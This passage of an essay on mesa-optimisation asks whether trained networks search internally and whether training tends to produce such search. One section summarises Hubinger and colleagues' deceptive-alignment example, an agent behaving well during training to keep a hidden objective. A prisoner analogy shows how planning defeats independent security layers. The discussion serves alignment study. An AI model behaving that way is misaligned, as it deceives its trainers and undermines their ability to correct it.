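Each row changes the original grid, and the figures for breadth-first search assume that its map is up to date.

The distance-reducer also shows how whether a system counts as an optimiser can depend on its internal structure. Suppose its sensor is replaced with a map and the stored coordinates of the goal. It now calculates the grid distance to the goal from each neighbouring square and moves to the square with the shortest distance, provided that this is shorter than its current distance. On this grid it behaves exactly as before, still stopping at (2,3). But it now has a space of up to four options, a score for each and a represented objective, so it meets the letter of the 2019 definition, while the original does not. Either the definition needs to require a minimum amount of search,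 or it includes some very weak optimisers.

### Five tests

Moving the wall from (3,2) to (3,1) reveals the memorised list at once, because the list takes the device into a dead end and then back down to (2,3). The wall-follower adapts to the move without searching. Its lack of search shows only when someone adds the extra wall at (3,1). It then turns the wrong way and circles most of the grid, taking 14 moves when 8 would do. A more elaborate set of rules could avoid even that mistake without searching. Failure doesn't rule out search either, because breadth-first search with an out-of-date map will plan a route through a wall. A reader of *Selection vs Control* objected to treating internal search as a special case of steering the world, because a system can search well over a wrong model and achieve nothing outside it.

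Moving the goal also shows that the device is following a list. With the goal at (5,1), the device passes straight over the new goal on its way to the old one. But the same change lets the distance-reducer succeed where it had failed, because it can now get closer to the goal at every step. So a system that reaches new goals may simply have a sensor that tracks them.

Allowing more computation before the device moves makes no difference to the list or to either controller, but it helps a version of breadth-first search that stops after a set number of rounds and heads for the marked square with the lowest grid distance. With one to five rounds, this search finds no square closer than distance 3, so it does no better than the distance-reducer. It reaches a square at distance 2 with six rounds, distance 1 with seven and the goal with eight. Improvement with extra computation is therefore a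 sign of search, but not conclusive, because Flint's square-root program also gets closer to its answer with more steps while holding only one guess at a time.

Altering the stored goal changes the device but not the grid. Changing the (5,3) in the search program's memory to (5,1) makes the device take an efficient six-move route to an empty square and stop there. The device can be retargeted through a variable that encodes the end point, which the list doesn't have. However, this test detects a represented objective, not a search, because the distance-reducer with stored coordinates would also change course and would still get stuck behind walls. Presumably so would Demski's missile.

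The remaining test is whether the system represents alternatives. After four rounds, breadth-first search has marked both (3,1) and (3,5), the squares just beyond each end of the wall, although its final route will use only one of them. Nothing in the other three devices corresponds to a route they don't take. This test bears most directly on the definition, but it is the hardest to apply to a trained network because the activations aren't labelled. Even if a pattern in them matches an alternative route, the network might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the network's choice changes, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network.

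The result can also depend on when one looks. Suppose a program runs breadth-first search outward from the goal once and saves each square's distance from the goal. A device with those numbers can reach the goal by stepping to a lower-numbered square each time. It reads 7 at (2,3) and 6 at (2,2), so it doesn't get stuck there, and it arrives in eight moves without considering any routes. The search happened earlier, and the saved numbers can become wrong if a wall moves.

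### Whether harmful goal pursuit needs search

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who doubted that even people meet the 2019 definition, thought it too narrow for the danger it was meant to capture. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* he estimated that a brain considers at most three or four alternatives before acting and relies mostly on heuristics. He also doubted that it compares those few alternatives against an explicit objective.

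Wei Dai was unconvinced. He argued that people who plan a terrorist attack surely search for strategies that serve their aim, and that the objective could be encoded in the brain's connections. Barnett replied that he meant ordinary conduct, such as walking around, finding food or working at a job. He also said that an objective should count as "explicit" only if one could easily extract it, which he predicted would be very hard with a human brain. Much of this disagreement is about the word "explicit". The 2019 paper doesn't specify how easily an observer must be able to read an objective before it counts as represented.

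Barnett's other argument doesn't depend on the brain. He had proposed an environment in which an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards. At test time, the proportions are reversed. An agent that still goes after keys will collect more than it can use and neglect the few chests. Researchers later trained an agent where keys were rare, and it did collect too many once they were common.

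A small feed-forward network could do this without searching, by following a wall until a key comes into view and then moving toward it. Barnett granted that the network picks each action by taking a maximum over its output layer, but said that it does no other selection. The distance-reducer with stored coordinates raises the same difficulty, since taking the highest of a few numbers is formally a search, but a trivial one. Barnett recommended worrying instead about "malign generalisation", a term he traced to Hjalmar Wijk, in which a system trained for one thing does something else in use, with results so bad that its makers would have preferred it to fail completely.

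Wei Dai asked for a realistic example of malign generalisation that involved no learned optimiser. Barnett responded with *Malign generalization without internal search*, which describes a simulated lunar lander trained with a landing pad that is always red. The lander might learn three rules: fire the right thruster a little harder if red ground is to the left, fire the left one a little harder if it is to the right, and fire both equally if it is directly below. If this lander is then placed above a red crater and a blue landing pad, it will steer competently into the crater without comparing any alternatives.

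Barnett also claimed that an agent built from rules like these could be highly capable if the rules called on sophisticated subroutines, such as ones that prove theorems or plan routes. He acknowledged that some of those subroutines would search, but said the error would lie in the outer rules that decide which subroutine to run. Hubinger answered that this is still optimisation, with an objective that switches from case to case. He added that a system seems to need optimisation to acquire capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he said he was uncertain about this. Barnett's counterexample was a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to describe the rule this person follows, though one could invent an objective that they maximise. With enough special cases, describing a system by its objective explains no more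 than its code does.

Barnett's lander example shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without searching, but not how far such competence can go. Heading for the wrong patch of ground is far from a catastrophe, so the example doesn't fully establish his general claim. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, argues that useful superhuman capabilities require some model of why actions lead to outcomes, because nothing else lets a system handle new obstacles and still succeed. The wall-follower handles some new obstacles without such a model, but its rule works only because the grid is small and a wrong turn wastes just a few moves. A system that learns about obstacles by running into them will do badly where one wrong turn is fatal. Even so, Demski's missile would have the kind of model Gillen describes without searching.

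One reader of Barnett's first essay thought that it didn't matter whether search explains most of what a system does. An example with three prisoners illustrates the point. Alice thinks about escape every waking moment. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and planning his escape. A prison with five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999 per cent certainty, because all five would have to fail by chance at the same time. That figure assumes that the layers fail independently. Bob's planning breaks that assumption, because he will look for a way to make them all fail at once, so the risk he poses is much more like Alice's. A small amount of search may therefore be enough to matter, and Barnett's remark that people rarely optimise explicitly is not very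 reassuring.

The choice of definition also affects which safeguards people build. If a dangerous system must contain a clean objective, researchers can try to read that objective out of the weights and check it. That method could miss the lunar lander, which has only rules, and perhaps Bob as well. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, one commenter worried mainly about systems that it makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal, whatever their mechanism, when that goal differs from the one used in training. This category is narrower than all harmful failures to generalise, but broader than systems with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors largely agreed. He was happy to drop the claim that such agents are well described as optimisers, provided that people kept the claim that their goals can differ from the reward.

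### Errors that point the same way

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski states the case for a broad definition based on consequences. If a system that searches and a system that merely steers are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the results are the same. If steering turns out to be less dangerous, it is easier to guard against, but that doesn't justify leaving it out. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* adds a practical reason to include steering, since it concedes that training might still favour it. Richard Ngo pointed out, however, that Demski's category includes any highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are wholly short-sighted, such as one that answers each question with no regard to anything later.

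The same essay also gives the best reason for treating systems with a represented objective as a special danger. A network without one might learn a harmful habit by overgeneralising from its training, but there is little reason to expect its next bad habit to serve the same end. It is also hard to see why training would give it effective strategies for something it was never trained to do.

Suppose a system handles ten kinds of situation with ten separate rules, and each rule has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong under new conditions. On average, one rule fails. If the failures are independent, all ten rules fail together about once in ten billion cases, and even then the failures need not have anything in common. A second system handles the same ten situations by working out what serves a single stored objective, which has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. It also fails in one situation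 out of ten on average, but when the objective is wrong it fails in all ten, and every failure serves that same wrong objective.

This argument is weakest in the case of the lunar lander. Its three rules don't fail independently, because all of them depend on where the red ground is, and together they steer consistently toward the wrong place. Its detector for red ground could be seen as a rudimentary represented objective. Another possible explanation is that rules learned from the same data will often share a mistake, so their errors can point the same way without any objective behind them. Neither side of this exchange tried to answer the empirical question of how common such shared mistakes are in large networks.

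Deliberate deception is harder to get from rules alone. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that behaves well during training in order to keep an objective its trainers would remove. This requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some model of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three.

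To prefer three visits to one, the agent must represent both its objective and the later consequences of its present choice, but it may not have to search for the plan. Demski points out that a system can keep its knowledge of the goal and of the world separate and combine them by direct calculation, much as calculus finds a minimum without trying candidates. Training can then raise the system's score by improving its knowledge of the world without changing its goal, which is one of the main ingredients of deception.

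## Whether the two lie on one scale, and what "precursor" could mean

Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* lists methods of finding good answers, from explicit search to pure memory, and asks where to draw the line. All of them can be tried on one small problem. Given an even number $b$ from 0 to 200, find the whole number $x$ from 0 to 100 that minimises $x^2 - bx$. The answer is always $b/2$, so for $b = 66$ it is 33.

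| Item on Demski's list | A program for this problem | Candidates it examines for $b = 66$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | scores every number from 0 to 100 | 101 |
| Heuristic search | scores every tenth number, then the ten numbers closest to the best one | 21 |
| Binary search or Newton's method | checks the slope at the midpoint and discards half the range, repeatedly | 5 |
| Calculus | differentiates, then solves for where the slope is zero | none |
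| Decision tree | asks which quarter of its range $b$ lies in and returns a middling answer | none (returns 37) |
| Lookup table | reads off a stored answer | none |

The third row describes binary search. Newton's method also repeats a step, but on this problem it lands on $b/2$ in a single step from any starting point, because

$$x - \frac{2x - b}{2} = \frac{b}{2}.$$

The calculus program does the same arithmetic, so whether Newton's method counts as iterating or as computing the answer directly depends on the problem. Demski proposes worrying about everything on the list without drawing the line.

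However, the list does have a step between the programs that use the objective's formula and those that don't. If the objective changes to $x^2 - 2bx$, the minimum for $b = 66$ moves from 33 to 66. The first four programs find 66 once someone gives them the new formula. The decision tree and the lookup table, which don't use a formula, still return 37 and 33. A program that halves $b$ would also return 33, because it contains only the result of calculus that someone did on the old objective.

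Flint reaches a similar conclusion from a different series. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless something blocks it. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is there, it will lift the ball over a barrier. Flint holds that a sequence of systems connects these two cases, differing only in robustness. But he describes only the two ends, and he notes that the robot adds new weaknesses, since one flipped bit in its memory could disable it or make it move the ball to the highest point instead. The system with the robot is more robust in some respects and more fragile in others, so ranking the two requires deciding which disturbances matter most.

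The two series don't measure the same thing either. Demski's runs from search to stored answers, while Flint's has a ball on a slope, which stores nothing, at its weak end. Newton's method follows local slopes much as gradient descent does, but it is near the search end of Demski's series rather than at the weak end with Flint's ball. Accepting both series therefore doesn't give us a single scale from the bacterium to the Sokoban network.

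### Solving each case afresh, or learning the answers

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* fills the gap in another way. A direct optimiser solves each case when it meets it:

$$x^*(b) = \arg\min_x f(x, b).$$

An amortised optimiser learns a map from cases to answers beforehand. Training takes a set of cases $b_i$ with good answers $x_i$ and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ until the map $g_\phi$ fits them:

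$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(g_\phi(b_i),\, x_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far each output is from the right answer. After that, a new case only requires evaluating $g_{\phi^*}(b)$. "Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over many uses. If solving a case afresh costs 100 units of computation, while learning the map costs 10,000 and each use of it costs 1, the map works out cheaper in total from the 102nd case onward.

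On this account nearly all of machine learning is amortised, including model-free reinforcement learning, while a planner that searches a tree of moves is direct. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best answer there is, but the amortised one would end up with the best possible summary of its training data, which may not contain the best answer. In chess, an amortised player has to train on millions of games, whereas a program with tree search needs only the rules and enough computing time.

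Many working systems are mixtures. The Go program AlphaGo and the later EfficientZero both use search, but learned networks suggest which moves to examine and estimate how good a position is. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) sorts learned models by their access to the objective. A fully amortised model never uses it, and a semi-amortised one uses some information about it. The decision tree above becomes semi-amortised if a few steps of gradient descent follow its guess. For $b = 66$ it guesses 37, and with a step size of 1/4 the next values are 35, 34 and 33.5. The number of steps sets how much the system relies on calculation rather than memory. With the changed objective, whose minimum is at 66, the guess of 37 is off by 29, but each step halves the error and five steps bring it below 1.

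Performance can change gradually along a scale even where the mechanism changes abruptly. Going from zero steps to one barely changes what the program achieves, but it changes how the program works, because with zero steps the program doesn't use the objective.

The refinement steps are also hill-climbing with the sign reversed, and they compare no alternatives. Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation by when the work is done, so his distinction doesn't match the one between search and simple dynamics. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of his essay, treats the two as ends of a spectrum and places people somewhere in between. A reader of the summary objected that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. The main difference is that engineers can write a direct optimiser by hand, while a mesa-optimiser has to come out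 of training.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* applies the idea of a continuum to trained networks. It compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. With no time for a proper tree search, the grandmaster relies on heuristics, many of which came from slower searches in the past. The essay predicts that networks contain a messy stack of heuristics, some of them resembling pieces of a search, with no point at which a model starts to optimise. The main reason is that a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many steps in one pass, and copying the same search routine into layer after layer would waste capacity. A reader replied that a general routine might be worth the capacity if it reduced errors on many tasks at once. The argument also depends on the network having no loops, but the Sokoban network has loops.

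As evidence, the essay cites AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Without tree search, its network still had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3055. The essay wrongly places this above the best human players, but it is only a little below the 3144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. This shows how well a network can play in a single pass but, as the essay acknowledges, not whether it simulates moves internally.

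### Maps that can be wrong, and valleys

The case for a real break begins with a failure that only some systems can have. According to *Selection vs Control*, a controller with a search inside it can be scored both on how good an option it finds in its model and on how well it does in the actual environment. It can find a perfect option in its model and still do very badly in the environment. A ball can't fail this way because it has only the second score.

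Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* attributes the extra failures to the map. In the rock example, the first method needs only a working balance, while the spreadsheet also needs a scale that hasn't drifted, sufficiently precise readings, uncorrupted data and a way to find the chosen rock again. Wentworth also claims that alternatives exist only in a model, since the world contains only what actually happens.

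Several readers thought the difference was one of degree. A missile might fly by GPS until it is near its target and then switch to its own sensors. Someone with only a balance could sort 1,000 rocks by weight in roughly 10,000 comparisons, and would then need only about ten more to place a new reference weight. The sorted row is made of real rocks, but it can be used like a map. Another reader objected that both methods store information in physical systems. They do, but only the spreadsheet can be wrong about the rocks, so this objection seems weaker.

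The hardest objection to the break view concerns very crude maps. One reader, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggested that even a thermostat searches a map, though an extremely abstract one with two states. If that counts, so does the bacterium's chemical record of the concentration a few seconds ago, and this record can mislead it. If someone stirs sugar evenly into the dish, the cell will register a rise and lengthen its runs, although there is no gradient to climb. The cell has made an error about the world, but it has no plan that would have worked if the record had been right.

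Search is also supposed to cross valleys that local steps can't. *Control vs Selection* contrasts a heat-seeking missile, which steers step by step toward more heat, with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. On the two-hilled function from earlier, such a device could measure heights of −9, 0.5, 0, 1.5 and −7 at the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It would then pick the higher hill, while the small-step climber stays on the lower one.

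Simulated annealing can cross valleys using only local steps, so crossing valleys doesn't work as the dividing line. The program makes small random changes to a single candidate and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that lowers the score by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$, the "temperature", falls as the program runs. The lower hill stands about 0.55 above the dip that separates it from the higher one. If the program proposes a run of downhill steps into the dip, it accepts them all with probability $e^{-0.55/T}$, which is about one in three at $T = 0.5$ and one in 60,000 at $T = 0.05$. So it crosses the valley early on and settles later. Demski takes annealing as the standard example of selection, yet it imitates a cooling metal, in which heat shakes atoms out of poor arrangements and nothing represents a better one. Crossing valleys therefore only separates strict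 climbers from everything else. The remaining difference is that a bad step wastes some of the annealing program's computing time, while it physically moves a bacterium the wrong way.

Demski's missile, which has a world-model but does no search, shows that the map argument doesn't depend on search. Suppose the missile flies at 5 metres per second and its model has the target 100 metres ahead, moving away at 3 metres per second. A formula puts the meeting after $100/(5-3) = 50$ seconds, at 250 metres. If the target is actually moving at 4 metres per second, it will be 50 metres beyond that point when the missile arrives. The missile misses because its model is wrong, even though the calculation is correct and the missile never compared any courses.

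A solver that computes the answer directly is a difficult case for both sides. On $x^2 - bx$ it finds the one point where the slope is zero and returns it, so it has an objective but no alternatives to compare. On the two-hilled function it finds three such points, near −0.93, −0.13 and 1.06, and has to compare their heights to select one. The same method therefore meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser on the second problem but arguably not on the first, easier one.

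Some of these differences are differences in kind, as the break view holds. But having a model, using an objective and comparing alternatives are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. So there is no single gap between simple dynamics and search that a mixture could fill.

### A scale is not a history

Even if the intermediate cases formed one smooth scale, it wouldn't follow that anything moves along it. Living animals have eyes of many grades, from light-sensitive patches to eyes with lenses. The series shows that each grade is useful, which answers the objection that half an eye would be worthless, but no animal in it descends from the others. Similarly, Demski's list shows that designs between memory and search can work, but adjacent designs on the list may need completely different weights. Training in small steps might then never get from one to the other.

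Search can also come before heuristics. The grandmaster's quick heuristics came from slow searches, and AlphaGo Zero's designers trained its network to imitate the moves that its own tree search selected. Someone who only ranked the finished players by how much they search would probably guess that the heuristics came first.

### Four senses of "precursor"

A precursor can be a producer, which makes the later thing but need not resemble it, as a potter makes a pot. In this sense, the claim is that hill-climbing during training makes networks that optimise as they run. This is trivially true of any trained network that searches, because training set its weights, so the claim is worth testing only if it is about how often this happens and under what conditions. It would gain support if networks on many different tasks searched after training but not before, without anyone having built in a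 search or supplied examples of one. It would lose support if networks on tasks that reward planning used only heuristics. It would also lose support if someone generated networks at random, kept the best and found internal search just as often, because the demands of the task would then explain the search without hill-climbing.

Millidge uses this sense in his postscript on learned optimisers, where he asks whether amortised training tends to create direct optimisers inside the map it learns. He thought, with little confidence, that powerful ones would be hard to form in a fixed-length pass without loops or branching. But a language model's output feeds back into it as input, so he thought an optimiser could still be spread over many passes.

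Simple dynamics might instead be a component of a learned optimiser. Ordinary search programs already have parts like this. *Selection vs Control* points out that a clever search has to choose which option to evaluate next, and since every evaluation uses computing time it can't recover, the part that chooses acts as a controller. The equivalent in a trained network would be a mechanism that improves a candidate plan through small local changes. If researchers found one and disabling it ruined the network's planning, that would be good evidence for the component claim. If the planning survived, or if the network produced whole plans and compared them without local improvement, the claim would be false of that network.

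*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes a similar-sounding prediction about the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of different weights and values to carry the most value within a weight limit. It predicts that a network trained on small versions of the problem will not rediscover the exact textbook methods, recursion and dynamic programming, but will use heuristics that share some aspects of them. A reader expected the network to learn dynamic programming if it had more layers than the maximum weight, and one of the essay's authors replied that such a finding would change their view quite a bit. However, a heuristic need not involve hill-climbing, so a planner made entirely of heuristics would support this prediction without showing that hill-climbing is one of the planner's components.

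The earlier-stage claim is about how a single system changes over time, so testing it requires copies of a network saved at intervals during training. Early copies should behave like the distance-reducer on the grid, and later ones should represent routes they don't take. The later mechanism should also reuse parts of the earlier one, so that damaging those parts midway through training delays or prevents search. It would count against the claim if search appeared with no simple stage before it, or if a separate mechanism developed alongside the simple one and replaced it. Comparing different models is not enough. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects GPT-2 to do a little internal optimisation, GPT-3 more and GPT-4 more still. Even if that is right, it doesn't show one stage developing into another, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 separately from GPT-2.

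If none of these links exists, simple dynamics are only a neighbour of learned optimisation, in the way that sharks are neighbours of dolphins. The two animals have similar shapes because the shape suits fast swimming, and neither inherited it from the other. Neighbours can lie close together on a smooth scale, so evidence of continuity doesn't count against this reading, but evidence for any of the other three links would. This reading is more plausible for the ball and the bacterium than for gradient descent, which certainly produces whatever a trained network does.

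Only repeated failures to find a link, using methods that could have found one, would support the neighbour reading. Such evidence may be hard to get. The same essay predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. If internal search varies that much between tasks, a method that detects it in one could easily miss it in another.

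## Whether training by hill-climbing tends to produce internal search

The open part of the producer claim is how readily hill-climbing leads to search, since training might nearly always produce heuristics instead. The standard argument for expecting search, from Hubinger and colleagues, is that general methods do better on varied tasks, search is a short general method, and training favours short solutions.

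### Varied tasks reward general methods

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits and assume that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. These can come from either training or the network as it runs.

In their model, a task comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training has $P$ bits to spend. A network that can do $x$ bits of search on any variant costs $f(x)$ of those bits. The rest go into tuning responses, and training has to spread them over all $N$ variants. Each variant therefore receives

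$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more bit of search adds a full bit to every variant and reduces each variant's tuning by only $f'(x)/N$ bits. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as the next bit takes less than $N$ bits of training.

For example, suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 20 variants, the best amount of search is 10 bits, which only raises what each variant receives from 500 bits to 505. With 200 variants, it is best to devote all of $P$ to search, which gives each variant 100 bits instead of 50. With 2,000 variants, doing the same gives each variant 100 bits instead of 5.

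Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important is that no two variants have anything in common. A rule such as "follow the wall on the right" helps in many mazes at once, so the bits used for that rule don't have to be divided by $N$. The model shows that search beats memorised responses when tasks vary, but it doesn't compare search with general heuristics.

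They also suggest that search could arise from learning to predict people, regardless of the number of variants. People often optimise, so a network that learns to predict them may acquire machinery for reasoning about optimisation, and could then use it to optimise.

### Search is a short general method

A ten-by-ten grid with thin walls between some of its squares has 100 open squares. One way to navigate it is to store the right first move for every start and goal. This table has 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries, each using two bits to pick one of four directions, for a total of 19,800 bits. A different wall layout needs a different table, and there are 180 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, so there are about $10^{54}$ layouts.

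A breadth-first search routine might take 4,000 bits to write down, and because it reads the walls from its input, the same routine works for every layout. The tables for a thousand layouts would need 19.8 million bits.

The saving disappears if the task is narrow enough. No shortest route on this grid has more than 99 moves, so a device that only ever makes one trip needs at most 198 bits to store its route. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a process that selects short programs might find a general maze-solver even if it trains on a single maze, provided the maze is long and complicated. At two bits a move, the 4,000-bit routine would be shorter only if the route had more than 2,000 moves.

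Short rules that don't use search can also solve some mazes. In a 100-square maze where exactly one route joins any two squares, a device that keeps a wall on its right will visit every square, including the goal, and return to its start after 198 moves. Its rule is shorter than breadth-first search, so selecting only for short descriptions would favour the wall-follower. Search has the advantage only if training also rewards short routes, or if some walls form islands that a wall-follower would circle forever.

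### Whether training favours short solutions

Training has no explicit instruction to keep a network's algorithm short, so a preference for short algorithms has to come from something else. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) lists three possible sources: explicit penalties on the weights, neural networks' built-in tendency to fit simple functions, and the network's limited size, which forces it to use compact algorithms.

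In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) gives a further reason based on counting. Suppose a network has 20 weights, each with two possible values. A solution that depends on only 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings of the weights implement it. A solution that depends on 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings implement it. A random setting is 1,024 times as likely to implement the first solution as the second. Gradient descent starts from random weights, so it should find compact solutions, which depend on few weights, more easily.

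Ivan Vendrov rejects this premise in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* and in his exchanges with readers. He thinks training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. Many training runs use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Suppose ten inputs are always 1 and the output should be 10. A single weight of 10 has a sum of squares of 100, while ten weights of 1 have a sum of squares of 10, so weight decay favours using ten connections over one.

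Vendrov also doubted the counting argument because large networks compress poorly. If most of GPT-3's 175 billion weights were free to vary, he reasoned in 2022, people should be able to train a copy with a tenth or a hundredth as many. He had the impression that performance collapsed after the number of weights was cut by about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having even half the weights free would make a large difference. If each weight that matters must fall within a tenth of its range, freeing 50 weights out of 100 makes the solution's share of the space $10^{50}$ times larger. The free directions may also combine many weights, in which case deleting individual weights would not remove them.

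Bushnaq had unpublished mathematics suggesting that solutions with fewer independent features occupy broader regions, which would link small weights more closely to simplicity. Vendrov said he would change his view if the two were equivalent. He also cited an experiment in which weight decay slowly replaced memorised answers with a general algorithm. This is evidence that training favours general methods, but it doesn't show that the general method will be a search.

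### Paying for search at run time

Vendrov's main objection is that description length doesn't measure how much computation a program needs to run. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is tiny, but ten items take about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often choose short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, so they may overestimate how natural search is.

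A network's designers fix in advance how much computation it can use. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimises the weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Any computation or memory the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better set of learned responses, and training does not reward a shorter description.

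If each round of breadth-first search takes one step, a 50-step network can find routes of up to 50 moves on the ten-by-ten grid, but walls can turn the grid into a single corridor 99 moves long. A stored table gives the first move of any route in one look-up, but a network with a million 16-bit weights has storage for at most about 800 tables.

If training uses the same 500 layouts throughout, the tables fit and are faster than search, but they are useless if every layout is new. Vendrov concedes that training might well produce search in environments of the second kind, such as randomised mazes, where heuristics have few regularities to exploit. The variety of the task then matters more than how short the program is. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, focused on variety and argued that a system is under direct pressure to solve problems generally if it often meets situations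 it can't have memorised and failure is fatal to it. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues already expected a penalty on running time to discourage learned optimisers, because it would favour heuristics worked out beforehand, during training. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates for a problem can never be a learned optimiser. They expected memory to encourage learned optimisers, since a network that carries results from one step to the next has more time to finish a computation.

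The limit on serial steps is also looser than it was in 2022. Developers now train language models to write out long reasoning before answering, which spreads the computation over many passes. A model can use these extra steps to search, though it doesn't have to.

### Two meanings of "search"

Wentworth thinks the objection that search is inefficient applies only to "babble and prune", his name for a crude kind of search that generates whole candidates and then discards the bad ones. People rarely plan this way. In his example, someone who needs groceries starts with a tight constraint, such as a full calendar, and finds a free hour. They then choose a shop near wherever they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they also need to be going straight home afterwards. They do this without listing complete shopping trips and scoring them.

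Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process can be efficient because there are general ways to generate heuristics. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance from each square to the goal, which can guide the choice of squares to try.

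Estimating the remaining distance can greatly reduce the number of squares a search has to consider. Suppose the start is the top-left square of an open ten-by-ten grid and the goal is at the other end of the top row. Breadth-first search numbers at least 46 squares before it reaches the goal. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, scores each square by adding the steps taken to reach it to the distance that would remain if there were no walls. Every square in the top row scores 9 and every square just below scores 11, so A* goes straight along the row and scores only 19 squares.

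Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can go through Sacramento, and finding a way to Sacramento is another route-finding problem. A network that can use one routine for different goals doesn't need a separate routine for each subproblem. Training should therefore favour a search that is easy to retarget.

These arguments changed Vendrov's mind considerably. He came to expect algorithms like A* inside networks despite the resources they require, and thought the argument from general ways of generating heuristics was strong. He thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks with loops, because a network without loops can't call the same routine again within a pass.

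Some of the remaining disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates. Gradient descent qualifies, since it may improve a candidate millions of times. A person who weighs a few dozen ideas hardly qualifies, and the same would be true of a network that ran five internal steps of gradient descent from a well-chosen start. Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by direct calculation, doesn't qualify at all. Wentworth's definition easily covers the person, and Vendrov thought it would also cover Gauss–Jordan elimination.

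One reader objected that the broad definition seemed to cover every way of solving a problem, including look-up tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. The 9,900-entry table is a borderline case. It works for any start and any goal on its grid but is useless on another layout, so whether it qualifies depends on how broad a "broad class" has to be. *Searching for Search* holds that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn and no clear account of what "search" covers.

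Terminology aside, Vendrov and Wentworth agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce large-scale enumeration, and that networks facing new problems may learn something more efficient. They disagree over whether training favours short descriptions. A further question, which is factual rather than a matter of definition, is whether a network handles many goals with one shared mechanism or with a separate set of habits for each.

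### Partial versions that already help

Gradient descent is a local process, so it can miss a search algorithm even if the space of possible circuits includes one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a local process needs a path to the algorithm along which performance rises more or less steadily, and that a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it helps at all. This weakens the argument of one reader of Wentworth's essay, who considered it almost a tautology that training would find search because the space includes search algorithms.

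Their formula leaves this out because it selects the best $x$ directly. In the case with 200 variants, suppose that any search at all first takes up 4,000 bits. The best network now does about 77 bits of search, which is still better than the 50 bits of tuning available without it. But a network that has only just begun to search gives each variant about 30 bits, and it doesn't get back to 50 until it can do about 22 bits of search, so a process that accepts only improvements would stay at zero bits of search.

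Partial versions of search could be useful before the whole procedure exists. An estimate of how good each position is would help a network that merely reacts, and a prediction of what follows a move would help in any task that rewards prediction. Connecting the two gives a one-move look-ahead, and repeating the process gives a longer one. In a network with loops, the repetition may need hardly any new weights because the same weights run again. A network without loops has to learn another copy in a later layer.

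For hill-climbing to produce search, each added round of look-ahead must also bring some benefit. On the five-by-five grid from earlier, one to five rounds of search did no better than reducing the distance to the goal, so a network trained only on that grid would gain nothing from its first five rounds. If training instead mixes ten kinds of grid equally, with the first kind needing one round of look-ahead, the second needing two, and so on up to ten, each extra round raises the success rate by ten percentage points. Varied training can therefore make search easier to reach as well as more useful.

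Parts that are useless on their own are a harder case, but gradient descent can strengthen several of them at once. Let $a$ be the strength of a part that generates options and $b$ the strength of a part that evaluates them, and suppose that performance is $ab$. The slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $a$. If both are exactly zero, neither slope gives any push and nothing happens. If both start at 0.01, which is plausible because training starts from small random weights, they grow together:

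$$\frac{da}{dt} = b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a, \qquad a(t) = b(t) = 0.01\,e^{t}.$$

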